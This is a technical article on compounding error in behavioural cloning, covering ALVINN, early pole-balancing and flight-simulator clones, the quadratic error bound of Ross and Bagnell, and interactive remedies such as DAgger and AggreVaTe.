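# Compounding error in behavioural cloning

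## Copying an expert's actions, and why the copy meets new situations

Behavioural cloning builds a controller by imitating an expert. The expert, usually a person, performs a task while a computer records each situation and the action the expert took. A learning program then fits a rule that predicts the action from the situation. Engineers have used the method to drive cars, fly simulated aircraft and move robot arms. Training a language model on answers written by people has the same form. The method requires only recordings, without a mathematical model of the task or a score to maximise.

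The main weakness of behavioural cloning appears when the learned rule takes control. Each action affects the next situation, so a small mistake can lead to a situation that the recordings of the expert do not cover. The rule may do worse there, which takes it even further from its training data. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance compounding error.

### A car in its lane

In this example, a car has to stay in its lane on a straight road. Its state, s, is two numbers: y, the distance in metres from the centre of the lane, and θ, the angle between the car's heading and the lane. The action, a, is a steering direction from a short list that runs from sharp left to sharp right. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. The expert, with policy π_E, is the driver who supplies the recordings to be copied, and need not be the best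 possible driver. A rollout is one run of a policy in its environment, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in the task. At ten steering decisions a second, a one-minute drive has T = 600.

The last term is the state distribution d_π, which is how often each state occurs, averaged over the T steps, when π steers. The expert's state distribution is d_E. For a careful driver, d_E is narrow, with nearly all its weight on states where y and θ are close to zero.

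Behavioural cloning looks for the policy that minimises a loss ℓ averaged over the expert's states:

E_{s∼d_E} [ ℓ(s, π) ]

The simplest choice of ℓ(s, π) is the chance that π picks a different action from the expert in state s. The average is then the per-step error, ε. In practice, the learning program averages over the recorded state-action pairs, which are a sample from d_E.

Once the learned policy is driving, what matters is the same loss averaged over a different set of states:

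E_{s∼d_π} [ ℓ(s, π) ]

Only the subscript has changed, but π now appears twice, as the rule under test and as the source of the test cases. The dependence builds up one step at a time. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, then the distribution at step t + 1 follows from the one at step t:

d_{π,t+1}(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a d_{π,t}(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

P describes the car and the road, and both P and the starting distribution are the same whoever steers. So if π matched the expert exactly in every state the expert visits, the two distributions would stay equal to the end of the drive. They can differ only if π disagrees with the expert in one of those states, and the recursion then carries the difference into later steps.

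An example with invented but realistic numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres a second and the expert never strays more than 20 centimetres from the centre. The learned policy makes a steering error that leaves the car pointing one degree off the line of the lane, so it drifts sideways at about 35 centimetres a second. Within six steps, if nothing corrects it, y is larger than any value in the recordings. What the policy does next depends on how it extrapolates. It may well steer back, in which case the mistake has almost no effect. But the training data contain no example that would make it do so, and if the car is of ordinary width and holds its course, it will be over the lane marking in two or three seconds.

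### Why a good test score can mislead

Ordinary supervised learning avoids this difficulty because its predictions usually do not affect its inputs. If a program that sorts letters by handwritten postcode misreads a 7 as a 1, one letter goes to the wrong place, but the next envelope is the same as it would have been. The designers can therefore assume that training and test examples come independently from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, error on held-out examples is a fair estimate of error in use.

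An engineer can run the same check on a cloned driver by setting aside a tenth of the recordings and measuring how well the policy predicts the expert's actions in them. This gives a fair estimate of ε but very little information about the error under d_π, because the held-out states also come from the expert's driving. The engineer can't compute the error under d_π from the recordings at all, because that requires the expert's actions in the states the learner reaches, and nobody recorded the expert there. Longer recordings of the same careful driving can lower ε and so make departures rarer, but they add almost no information about what to do after a departure.

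Statisticians use the term dataset shift for a mismatch between the data used in training and the data encountered in use. The cause usually lies outside the predictor, as when snow covers the road markings or the owner fits a different camera. A cloned driver's states can shift even when the road, the weather and the car are exactly as they were during the recording, and an expert who took the wheel again would produce the old d_E. Policy-induced distribution shift here means the difference between the states in the demonstrations and those the learned policy reaches by its own actions.

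The difference between the states in the expert's data and the states the copy meets resembles what statisticians call covariate shift, where the inputs change in frequency but the right answer for each input stays the same. In practice, it differs because the designer cannot collect the new inputs beforehand. Which states occur depends on the policy, and retraining the policy changes them again.

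### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, described this difficulty before he had trained any network on human driving. His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. He trained the first version on 1,200 simulated road scenes (Pomerleau, 1989). The scene generator randomly varied the van's position relative to the road centre, and the correct output for each scene was the curve that would return the van to the centre. The training set therefore included off-centre states and their corrections from the start. The network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

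Pomerleau hoped next to train the network on real images while a person drove. He expected this training to lack examples of recovery, and warned that good driving alone would not teach the network enough, because it also needed to learn how to get back to the middle of the road after an error.

Pomerleau switched from simulated road scenes to a human driver because generating the scenes took about six hours of computer time, and multi-lane or off-road driving would have required a far more elaborate generator. By 1990, he had trained a smaller network from a person's driving in about five minutes, as described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The network took in a camera image reduced to 30 by 32 pixels and passed it through five hidden units to 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The training target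 was the direction in which the person was steering at that moment. This was behavioural cloning in the full sense, and it had the problem Pomerleau had predicted. Because the person kept to the middle of the road, the network received no examples of recovery from misalignment.

He remedied this by generating the missing states. For every camera image, software produced 14 more, shifted sideways by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, so that the van appeared to be out of place on the road. The software used perspective geometry and the camera's known position above the ground to work out each altered view. Each altered image also needed a new steering label, since the driver's choice was right only for the original. A simple steering model calculated the direction that would cancel the added shift and rotation and bring the van to the point, a fixed distance ahead, for which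 the driver had been heading. In the notation of the lane example, one recorded state with y and θ near zero became fifteen states spread around it, with actions that led back towards the driver's path.

Learning during the drive caused another problem. A long straight stretch produced so many similar images that the network could lose what it had learned about bends. To preserve some variety, Pomerleau kept a store of 200 examples and let the 15 new ones replace old ones with similar steering directions. After about 50 such rounds, with the person driving at roughly 4 miles an hour, the network could take over. Networks trained separately for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway each drove for up to half a mile, at speeds up to the van's limit of 20 miles an hour.

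In a companion paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau left out the rotation and shifted each image seven times to either side in steps of 25 centimetres. He wrote that the shifted examples eliminated the problem. The driving results are consistent with this, but neither paper reports results for a network trained without the altered images, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The method also requires calculating what the driver would have done. Geometry is enough for this when a van is a metre too far to the left on an empty road, but it helps much less when the right action depends on other traffic. Within these limits, altered or deliberately disturbed demonstrations are still a standard remedy.

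ALVINN also gives a clear example of the other kind of shift. One network learned to drive well in one direction along a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right. When the van went back the other way, it swerved from side to side. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found that the network had come to rely mainly on the ditch, which was now on the left. The operators had caused this mismatch by turning the van round, rather than the network causing it through its own steering errors. Training on images of a slightly displaced van on the outward journey would not have removed it.

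### The name, and the fragile clones

Pomerleau did not call his method behavioural cloning in these papers. The name comes from researchers with a different purpose, who wanted to capture skills that people can demonstrate but not explain. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, credits the phrase to Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, and cites a 1993 text. Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, also credit Michie and cite work from 1990 as well. In that earlier work, Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had a program learn to balance a pole on a moving cart from records of people doing it. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, calls this the first demonstration of behavioural cloning. Michie traced the approach back to a pole-balancing experiment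 he published with Chambers in 1969.

The group mostly used decision trees, which a person can read, whereas Pomerleau used a neural network. Their best-known experiment, described in *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992), used a flight simulator. Three people each flew a set course 30 times, from take-off through several turns to a landing, and the simulator logged about 90,000 control actions. The researchers divided the flights into seven stages. For each pilot and stage, they grew four trees, one each for the elevators, rollers, thrust and flaps. The resulting autopilot could fly the course, and it flew more smoothly than the pilot it had learned from. Sammut attributes this "clean-up effect" to pruning, in which the learning program removes branches based on a few inconsistent examples, and so removes many of the pilot's mistakes.

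Urbančič and Bratko trained clones to operate a simulated container crane, in which the load swings on a rope and the operator has to damp the swing before setting the load down. Like the clones trained to fly, these coped badly with disturbances and new starting positions, and Urbančič and Bratko report that even a slightly altered start could cause a clone serious trouble. They thought one likely reason was that the examples covered the space of possible situations poorly, but they gave more weight to the fact that a clone merely reacts and has no representation of the operator's goals. Bain and Sammut (2001) combine the two explanations in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, arguing that a clone can fail entirely outside the range of its training data and that, without goals, it has no flexible way to choose an action there.

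These reports are weaker evidence for compounding error than they may seem, because an experimenter who moves the starting point is causing ordinary dataset shift. The failures do show that the clones had not learned to recover, and a clone that drifts into an unfamiliar state through its own errors is no more able to recover than one that starts there. Sammut explains this much as Pomerleau did. In calm air, the pilot has nothing more to do once the aircraft is at the right height and heading, so the log contains few corrections. He cites later work by Arentz in which random disturbances during the recorded flights produced more robust clones.

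A cloned policy can also go wrong while staying in familiar states. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie describes a version of the pole-balancing game in which players score mainly by moving the cart back and forth across the middle of the track. A clone of an expert player held the cart near the middle, as the expert usually did, and balanced the pole more steadily than the expert, but it scored poorly. The expert's small errors and corrections had been carrying the cart across the middle, and the clone made too few of them. The clone's own actions did make its state distribution differ from the expert's, but no error had grown. The clone had learned to keep the cart near the middle but not to aim to cross it, and more examples of recovery would not have taught it that aim.

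A policy π trained on recordings of π_E has an average error of ε under d_E. If its error rate stayed at ε on the states it reaches itself, a rollout would contain about Tε mistakes, or six in a one-minute, 600-step drive with ε at one per cent. Compounding error is the additional error that arises because earlier mistakes change later states. It can be zero, but in the classic worst case the total error grows with the square of T. Its size depends on what the policy does just outside the expert's states and on how well the task tolerates mistakes, neither of which ε measures.

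## The argument that errors grow with the square of task length

The classic worst case comes from a theorem by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). The theorem gives an upper limit on how much worse than the expert a cloned policy can do if all we know about it is its per-step error. This limit grows with the square of the horizon.

### The theorem and its proof

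Let C(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in state s, a number between 0 and 1. In the lane example it could be 1 whenever the car is over the lane marking and 0 otherwise. The total cost of a policy, J(π), is the expected sum of these costs over the T steps of a rollout, so it lies between 0 and T. The expert π_E always takes the same action in a given state, and the learned policy π picks a different one with average probability ε over the expert's states. Then

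J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε

Bagnell's *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015) contrasts this quadratic growth with the Tε mistakes one would hope for from a policy with error ε per decision.

To see where T² comes from, suppose the expert and the learned policy drive identical cars on identical roads, starting from the same position and hit by the same gusts of wind at the same moments. The two cars stay in the same state as long as the learned policy chooses the expert's actions, so its first mistake happens in a state that the expert is also in.

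Let ε_t be the chance that π disagrees with the expert in the state the expert occupies at step t. These T numbers average ε, so they add up to Tε. The first mistake can come at step t only if π disagrees with the expert in the expert's state at that step, so the chance that it comes then is at most ε_t. The chance of any mistake during the rollout is therefore at most ε_1 + … + ε_T = Tε. This is called a union bound, and it holds whether or not the mistakes are independent.

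A rollout without a mistake has the same cost as the expert's. A rollout with a mistake can exceed the expert's cost by at most T, because the total cost of any rollout is between 0 and T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T, as the theorem states. One factor of T is the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other is the maximum number of steps on which that mistake can add cost.

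If a policy makes its first mistake at step t, it can incur extra cost only over the remaining T − t + 1 steps, including step t itself. The extra cost is then at most the sum of ε_t(T − t + 1). If the error rate is the same at every step, this sum is ½T(T + 1)ε, or about half the limit of T²ε. Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, a lecture at Heidelberg University, reaches the same sum by treating each step separately. If π has made no earlier mistake, the extra cost at that step is at most the chance of making one now, and if it has, at most 1. The sum can reach the full T²ε when the errors come early, because ε is an average over T steps and a policy can therefore have an error rate of Tε on the first step and none afterwards.

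### A case with numbers

Suppose that every step carries an independent chance ε of a mistake, that every step from the first mistake on costs 1, and that the expert's own cost is 0. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this case to give the intuition for the theorem. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs T − t + 1, so the expected cost is

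Σ_{t=1}^{T} (T − t + 1) ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) = T − (1 − ε)[1 − (1 − ε)^T]/ε

| T | ε | Cost if mistakes do not spread (Tε) | Expected cost in this case | Limit from the theorem (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 19 | 40 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 2 | 114 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

For a 100-step task, the spread of mistakes raises the expected cost from 1 to about 37 at an error rate of 1 per cent, and from 0.1 to 4.9 at 0.1 per cent. Individual rollouts can differ widely from these averages. At the lower error rate, about 90 per cent of rollouts contain no mistake and have zero cost, while the rest have an average cost of about 51.

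The table also shows that the cost grows with the square of T only while Tε is small. Doubling T from 100 to 200 multiplies the cost by 3.9 at ε = 0.001, but by only 3.1 at ε = 0.01. By T = 1,000, nearly every rollout at the higher error rate has already failed, so each further step adds almost exactly 1 to the cost. An experimenter who finds that cost rises in proportion to T therefore can't rule out compounding errors, because the policy may never recover from a mistake.

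In two of the table's rows, T²ε is larger than T, the maximum cost of any rollout. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore write the limit as the smaller of T and T²ε, up to a constant factor. For the one-minute drive, with T = 600 and ε at one per cent, T²ε is 3,600, so the theorem adds nothing to the known maximum of 600. Guaranteeing an extra cost of no more than 6 would require a per-step error of one in 60,000, which at ten decisions a second is one mistake in 100 minutes of the expert's driving.

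### What each premise contributes

The theorem uses 0-1 error, which counts any action that differs from the expert's as wrong. The two cars therefore stay together until the first mistake, because identical actions lead to identical states. This measure suits a policy that chooses from a short list of steering directions. A policy that outputs the steering angle as a real number will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, so its 0-1 error is close to 1 and the limit is useless. The argument also fails if error is measured as the average distance between the two angles. With continuous actions, such an error can grow as fast as 2^T, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026).

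The argument also works for any loss that is never smaller than the 0-1 error, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Logarithmic loss, the negative log of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action, allows a different analysis in which the dependence on T can change.

The second factor of T comes from the bound on each step's cost. If a single step could cost up to L, the limit would become LT²ε, as in Vodrahalli's course notes, *Imitation Learning* (2017). A crash that costs as much as a thousand ordinary bad steps would therefore raise the limit a thousandfold. If the task is scored only on whether it succeeded, the whole rollout costs 0 or 1, so a mistake can add at most 1. The same proof then gives Tε, because the policy must make a mistake to fail where the expert would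 have succeeded. The same policy can thus have a quadratic limit on its total cost and a linear limit on its failure rate.

The theorem is usable because ε is measured only on the expert's states, so it can be estimated from held-out recordings. But ε gives no information about what the learned policy does after leaving the expert's path, so the proof assumes the maximum loss at every remaining step, whether or not the policy recovers. A policy that steers back to the centre of the lane therefore gets the same guarantee as one that holds its course into the ditch, if they make the same mistakes in the centre.

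### Experts who vary their actions

The proof also needs an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Many people don't. A driver may pass an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next. Also in 2010, Syed and Schapire analysed behavioural cloning for an expert who may choose at random, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. They measured reward instead of cost and required the learned policy's error to be at most ε at each step, which is stricter than limiting the average error to ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the learned policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most 2√ε T².

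The square root arises because a disagreement with an expert whose actions vary at random is ambiguous. The learned policy may have chosen an action the expert rarely takes, or the expert may have happened to take an unusual one. Syed and Schapire pick a threshold δ and call a state good if the expert takes the learned policy's action there with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the overall disagreement is at most ε, the other states make up at most ε/δ of those the expert visits. By much the same reasoning as in Ross and Bagnell's proof, they can cause a loss of up to (ε/δ)T². In the good states, the learned policy always takes the expert's usual action, and omitting the rare alternatives can cause a loss of up to δT². Lowering δ reduces the second loss but raises the first. Their sum is smallest at δ = √ε, where it equals 2√ε T². If the expert is deterministic, there are no rare alternatives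 to omit, and the argument gives T²ε again.

Halving the guaranteed shortfall requires halving the error if the limit is proportional to ε, but cutting the error to a quarter if the limit is proportional to √ε. Syed and Schapire recover the linear dependence on ε for a nearly optimal expert, with a shortfall of at most 4εT³ + Δ, where Δ is the difference in total reward between the best possible policy and the expert. They explain this with an optimal expert who tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions in every state. No fixed rule can predict this expert with an error below one half, but both actions must be optimal because the expert is, so the copy loses nothing whichever it picks.

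If rewards are between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short by more than T, so a limit is informative only when it is below T. Both limits meet that condition only when ε is less than 1/(4T²), whereas Ross and Bagnell's limit requires only that ε be less than 1/T. For a 100-step task, that is the difference between one error in 40,000 decisions and one in 100. These figures partly reflect the method of proof and the choice of a copy that never varies its actions. Rajaraman and colleagues studied a copy that reproduces how often the expert took each action in each recorded state. For problems with a finite list of states, they found that the copy's guarantee is worse for a random expert than for a fixed one only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations.

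### Problems that reach the limit

Ross and Bagnell showed that no bound smaller than T²ε holds without further assumptions. Their example, which Sokolov works through in his lecture, has three states, s0, s1 and s2, and two actions, a1 and a2. Each rollout begins in s0, where the expert takes a1 and moves to s1. The expert then takes a2 for the rest of the task. It never visits s2, but would take a1 there. Each action that differs from the expert's counts as one error.

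The learned policy takes a1 in s0 with probability 1 − εT, where ε is at most 1/T, and takes a2 everywhere else, so it never errs in s1. The expert spends one of its T steps in s0, so an error rate of εT there averages εT × 1/T = ε over the whole task. If the policy errs in s0, it goes to s2 and takes a2 at every remaining step, so the rollout costs T. The expected cost is εT × T = T²ε, exactly the theorem's limit. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this is 10, about twice the cost in the table for the same average error, because every mistake now comes at the first step.

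Ross and colleagues give the formula for an expert whose own cost need not be zero:

J(π) = (1 − εT) J(π_E) + T²ε

With probability 1 − εT the learned policy has the same cost as the expert, J(π_E), and otherwise it has cost T. Its expected cost is therefore (1 − εT)J(π_E) + εT². This is εT J(π_E) less than the theorem's upper bound, so the two are equal only when the expert's cost is zero.

Matti Kääriäinen had found quadratic growth in 2006, in a problem with no vehicle or robot. A program labels each item in a sequence with 0 or 1, using the label before it as a clue. In training, it receives the correct previous label and makes an error with probability ε. In use, it has only its own previous label. Sokolov derives the result for a simple version in which the correct label is the same throughout and the program tends to repeat the label it has just given. Starting from a correct label,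 each prediction switches between right and wrong with probability ε and otherwise stays as it was. After t predictions, the chance of being wrong is ½[1 − (1 − 2ε)^t], and adding this up over T predictions gives the expected number of mistakes:

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

When Tε is small, this total is close to ½T(T + 1)ε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the total is 4.7 mistakes, nearly the same as in the earlier table, where a policy never recovers. At ε = 0.01, the total is 29 instead of 37, because a second error sometimes cancels the first. The total can't rise above about T/2, the average number of mistakes from guessing by coin flip.

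*Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009), a paper on labelling and other structured prediction problems, quotes Kääriäinen's formula and approximates it as T/2 for small ε or large T. This is misleading for small ε, because the approximation needs Tε to be large. At T = 100 and ε = 0.001, it gives 50 mistakes, while the formula gives 4.7.

Vodrahalli's notes describe a game with a similar structure. In each round, the player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons. After the first round, the correct button depends on both the picture and the player's previous answer, and changing either one reverses it. A learner that has learned this rule perfectly will still keep pressing the wrong button after one mistake, because it combines each new picture with a wrong previous answer. Only a second mistake would correct this, and the expert's demonstrations contain no mistakes.

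### From the worst case to a typical task

These examples show that a policy with per-step error ε can do as badly as the theorem allows, up to a constant factor, but not that most such policies do. In the three-state problem, suppose the learned policy took a1 in s2 instead of a2. Its per-step error would still be ε, since the expert never visits s2. But a wrong choice at the start would now cost 1 instead of T, and the expected cost would fall from T²ε to Tε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, changing this one action, in a state missing from the recordings, would reduce the expected cost from 10 to 0.1.

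The theorem gives only an upper bound on the extra cost, which can even be negative. The flight-simulator clones that flew more smoothly than their pilots often chose different actions from them, and 0-1 error would count every difference as a mistake.

The existence of a bad policy also doesn't mean that a learning program will tend to find it. Rajaraman and colleagues note that behavioural cloning has no error on Ross and Bagnell's example after a single demonstration, which shows the right action in both s0 and s1. They therefore asked how well any learner can do with N demonstrations of a task with |S| states. When the expert always takes the same action in a given state, cloning falls short of the expert by at most about |S|T²/N. They also built problems in which no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it can query the expert for the right action during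 its own rollouts. A task twice as long then needs four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee.

This is stronger evidence that the square is a real feature of some problems, but they are extreme ones, in which the learner knows nothing about what to do in a state it hasn't seen or where each action leads from there. Driving is different, because a car 30 centimetres from the centre of the lane needs much the same steering as one at 20. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) explain that in the hard problems the chance of having gone wrong by step t has to keep growing in proportion to t, as in the union bound. This happens only if the learner can't quickly undo its mistakes. A learner that knows in advance how every action changes the state can plan a way back, and they show that the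 best achievable guarantee then grows as T^(3/2) instead of T².

Bagnell describes a driving game in which the theorem's mechanism seems to be at work. A simple linear policy left the road three or four times a lap on average, and no amount of extra training data fixed this. The policy predicted a person's steering well, and its error on held-out data was close to its training error, which rules out the usual explanation that it had memorised its examples. The failures are good evidence that the policy's own driving was leading it into situations it handled badly, but they don't show whether the cost grows with the square of the distance driven. Testing that would require comparing tasks of different lengths.

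Bagnell advises against reading T too literally and suggests treating it as an effective horizon, such as the time over which one mistake can keep causing others. If a learned policy usually returns to the expert's path within k steps, each mistake adds at most about k to the cost, and the total extra cost is roughly kTε. For the 600-step drive with ε at one per cent, recovery within ten steps would mean an extra cost of about 60, compared with 501 if every step after the first mistake has a cost of 1. Ross and colleagues use a related quantity, recoverability, which is the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

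## Recoverable mistakes and expert labels on the learner's own states

Recoverability measures how forgiving a task is. For the exact definition, let Q_k(s, a) be the expected cost of the last k steps if the first of them is action a in state s and the expert chooses all the others. The recoverability u is the smallest number for which

Q_k(s, a) − Q_k(s, π_E(s)) ≤ u

holds for every action a and every state s that the learned policy can reach with k steps left. A large u means that mistakes are hard to repair.

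On a wide, empty road, the expert can undo a wrong turn of the wheel in about a second, so u is small and does not grow with the length of the drive. On a cliff road, one wrong turn can end the drive, and u is close to T. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, their notes on a lecture by Bagnell, draw the same contrast between walking across a flat field and walking along a mountain ridge, where missteps may be equally frequent but do far more harm.

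### Handing back control one step earlier

Ross and colleagues combine u with the learned policy's error rate on the states it reaches itself. This rate is written ε_π here to keep it apart from ε, the error rate on the expert's states. Their bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε_π

To prove it, imagine a series of drives. In the first, the learned policy steers for all T steps. In the second, it steers for T − 1 steps and the expert takes the last one. The expert takes over one step earlier each time, until in the final drive the expert steers throughout. Let J_t be the expected cost when the learned policy steers for the first t steps, so that J_T = J(π) and J_0 = J(π_E). Then

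J(π) − J(π_E) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} (J_t − J_{t−1})

The drives behind J_t and J_{t−1} differ only in who steers at step t. In both, the learned policy steers before that step, so the state distribution at step t is the same, and the expert steers afterwards. The expected costs are equal if the learned policy and the expert would choose the same action at step t, and differ by at most u otherwise. Each term in the sum is therefore at most u times the chance that they disagree at step t, in a state the learned policy has reached. These T chances average ε_π, so the sum is at most uTε_π.

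For the one-minute drive, with T = 600 and ε_π at one per cent, the extra cost is at most 30 on a road with u = 5. On the cliff, where u = 600, the limit is 3,600. The T²ε bound gives the same useless figure for a clone with ε at one per cent, so training on the learner's own states does not improve the guarantee there.

Mistakes are recoverable in the three-state problem that Ross and Bagnell used to reach the quadratic limit. An expert who took over in s2 would incur no further cost, so u = 1. The learned policy's error rate on its own states is εT, which is T times its error rate on the expert's states. The new bound therefore gives 1 × T × εT = T²ε, which is exactly the policy's expected cost. A single expert label in s2 would give the learner the action it is missing there.

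### Forward training and SMILe

The bound is useful only if there is a way to make ε_π small. In their 2010 paper, Ross and Bagnell proposed two ways to do this, both of which need an expert who stays available during training.

Forward training fits a separate policy for each step of the task. The expert first demonstrates the opening decision many times, and a learning program fits π_1 to those examples. Next, π_1 takes the first step of each new rollout and the expert takes the second, which gives the examples for π_2. Each later policy likewise learns from the expert's actions after the earlier policies have taken their steps, so it trains on the state distribution it will meet in use. If π_1 tends to drift left, the examples for π_2 show the expert steering back from the left. The bound then applies with ε_π equal to the average training error, apart from the usual gap between a sample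 and the full distribution. But a one-minute drive would need 600 policies, trained strictly in order, and the designer couldn't stop early because the later steps would have no policy.

SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) replaces the expert gradually. It starts with a controller that always uses the expert's action. In round n, SMILe runs the current controller and trains a new policy on the expert's actions in the states the controller reaches. It then shifts a probability of α(1 − α)^(n−1) from the expert to the new policy. After n rounds, the controller still uses the expert's action with probability (1 − α)^n, which for α = 0.1 is 12 per cent after 20 rounds. At the end, SMILe removes the expert and rescales the remaining probabilities.

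Because each change is small, each new policy trains on nearly the same states that the next controller will reach. But the proof requires very small changes, with α of the order of 1/T², and about T² log T rounds. For T = 600, T² alone is 360,000. The finished controller also picks at random among all the policies it has accumulated, including the poor early ones.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in their 2011 paper. Its authorship is sometimes confused: *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) credits it to Ross and Bagnell in 2010, but the methods in their paper of that year were forward training and SMILe. DAgger produces a single policy that always takes the same action in a given state:

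```
D ← empty dataset
π_1 ← any policy in the class Π
for i = 1 to N:
    run T-step rollouts; at each step the expert steers with
        probability β_i, and π_i steers otherwise
    for every state s in these rollouts, add (s, π_E(s)) to D
    π_{i+1} ← the policy in Π that best fits all of D
return the best of the policies on validation rollouts
```

The expert labels every state, whether the expert or the policy is steering. With β_1 = 1, the first round is ordinary behavioural cloning. In the simplest version, β_i is 0 after that, and the expert only supplies labels. Designers can also lower β_i gradually, so that the weak early policies spend less time in states that a better one would never reach. Keeping the old data in the training set preserves the policy's ability to drive in the middle of the road while it learns to return there.

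The guarantee rests on the theory of online learning, in which a learner commits to a policy in each round and only then finds out how that round's losses are calculated. In DAgger, the loss in round i is the average loss on the states that π_i reaches:

ℓ_i(π) = E_{s∼d_{π_i}} [ ℓ(s, π) ]

The learner's regret, γ_N, is the difference between its average loss over N rounds and the average loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. A no-regret learner is one whose γ_N shrinks to zero as N grows. With ε_N as the loss of that best single policy, the definition gives

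(1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{N} ℓ_i(π_i) = ε_N + γ_N

Every term on the left is the loss of a policy on its own states. At least one term in an average is no larger than the average, so at least one of the N policies has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states it reaches itself. If the loss is never smaller than the 0-1 error, this also limits ε_π. With enough data in each round, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger therefore finds a policy with

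J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) is an amount that does not grow with T.

Refitting to all the data so far is an online learning strategy called follow the leader. It has no regret if the loss is bounded and strongly convex, which means roughly that it curves upwards around a single best policy. As D grows, each new batch makes up a smaller fraction of the data, so the best fit changes less and less. Neural networks do not generally meet this condition on the loss. Bagnell notes that formal results exist only for learners such as linear predictors, kernel machines and Gaussian processes, though the method often works well with other learners.

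The guarantee also depends on ε_N, which is small only if a single policy in the class can match the expert on all the states collected, including those visited by poor early policies. Otherwise, the bound remains weak however long training continues. The bound applies to the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last. If each round contains only a few rollouts, the basic proof requires a number of rounds that grows with u²T². Whether DAgger needs fewer expert labels than cloning is a separate question that depends on the loss and the policy class.

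### Karts and obstacles

The 2011 experiments used two video games and simple linear predictors. In Super Tux Kart, the driving game in Bagnell's example, the policy set the steering five times a second from a screen image reduced to 25 by 19 pixels. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off at any point, and the game then put it back in the middle of the track. Each method trained for 20 rounds of one lap each, with about 1,000 examples per lap.

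Extra laps by the expert did not help the clone because they were nearly all alike. SMILe improved on cloning, but its policy still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and had stopped falling after 15. The methods used the same predictor and similar amounts of data, so the difference must come largely from which states the expert labelled.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The clone sometimes failed to jump in time and got stuck against the obstacle, because no demonstration began from that position. DAgger's rollouts reached the same positions, and the planner's labels showed how to get out of them.

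The average stage was about 4,250 units long. DAgger's policy travelled 2,980 units on average when the planner steered only in the first round, and 3,030 when the planner's share of control, β_i, halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the planner's occasional help freed Mario from obstacles, so the data contained fewer copies of the same stuck position. Learning was considerably slower when β_i fell by only a tenth each round.

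A third experiment shows that there is little to gain when earlier mistakes barely affect later inputs. The task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous predicted letter as a clue. A predictor that ignored the clue got 82 per cent of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter as the clue raised this to 83.6 per cent, and DAgger, which trained with the program's own predictions as the clue, reached 85.5 per cent. Most of each input was the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes could not change.

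### Counting the cost of each mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car driving near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's best action is to keep the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate. A policy that drives off at once could therefore have a low error rate on its own states. This doesn't contradict the bound, because u is close to T, but it means that minimising disagreement can favour a terrible policy.

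Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains on the cost of actions. In each rollout, the current policy steers until a randomly chosen step t, the program tries some action there, and the expert steers to the end. The program records the state, the step, the action and the total cost from step t onward. After many rollouts, it fits a policy that chooses actions with low expected cost, then adds data from rollouts with the new policy and fits again. A policy that cannot avoid all mistakes can therefore learn to make those that add little to the total cost.

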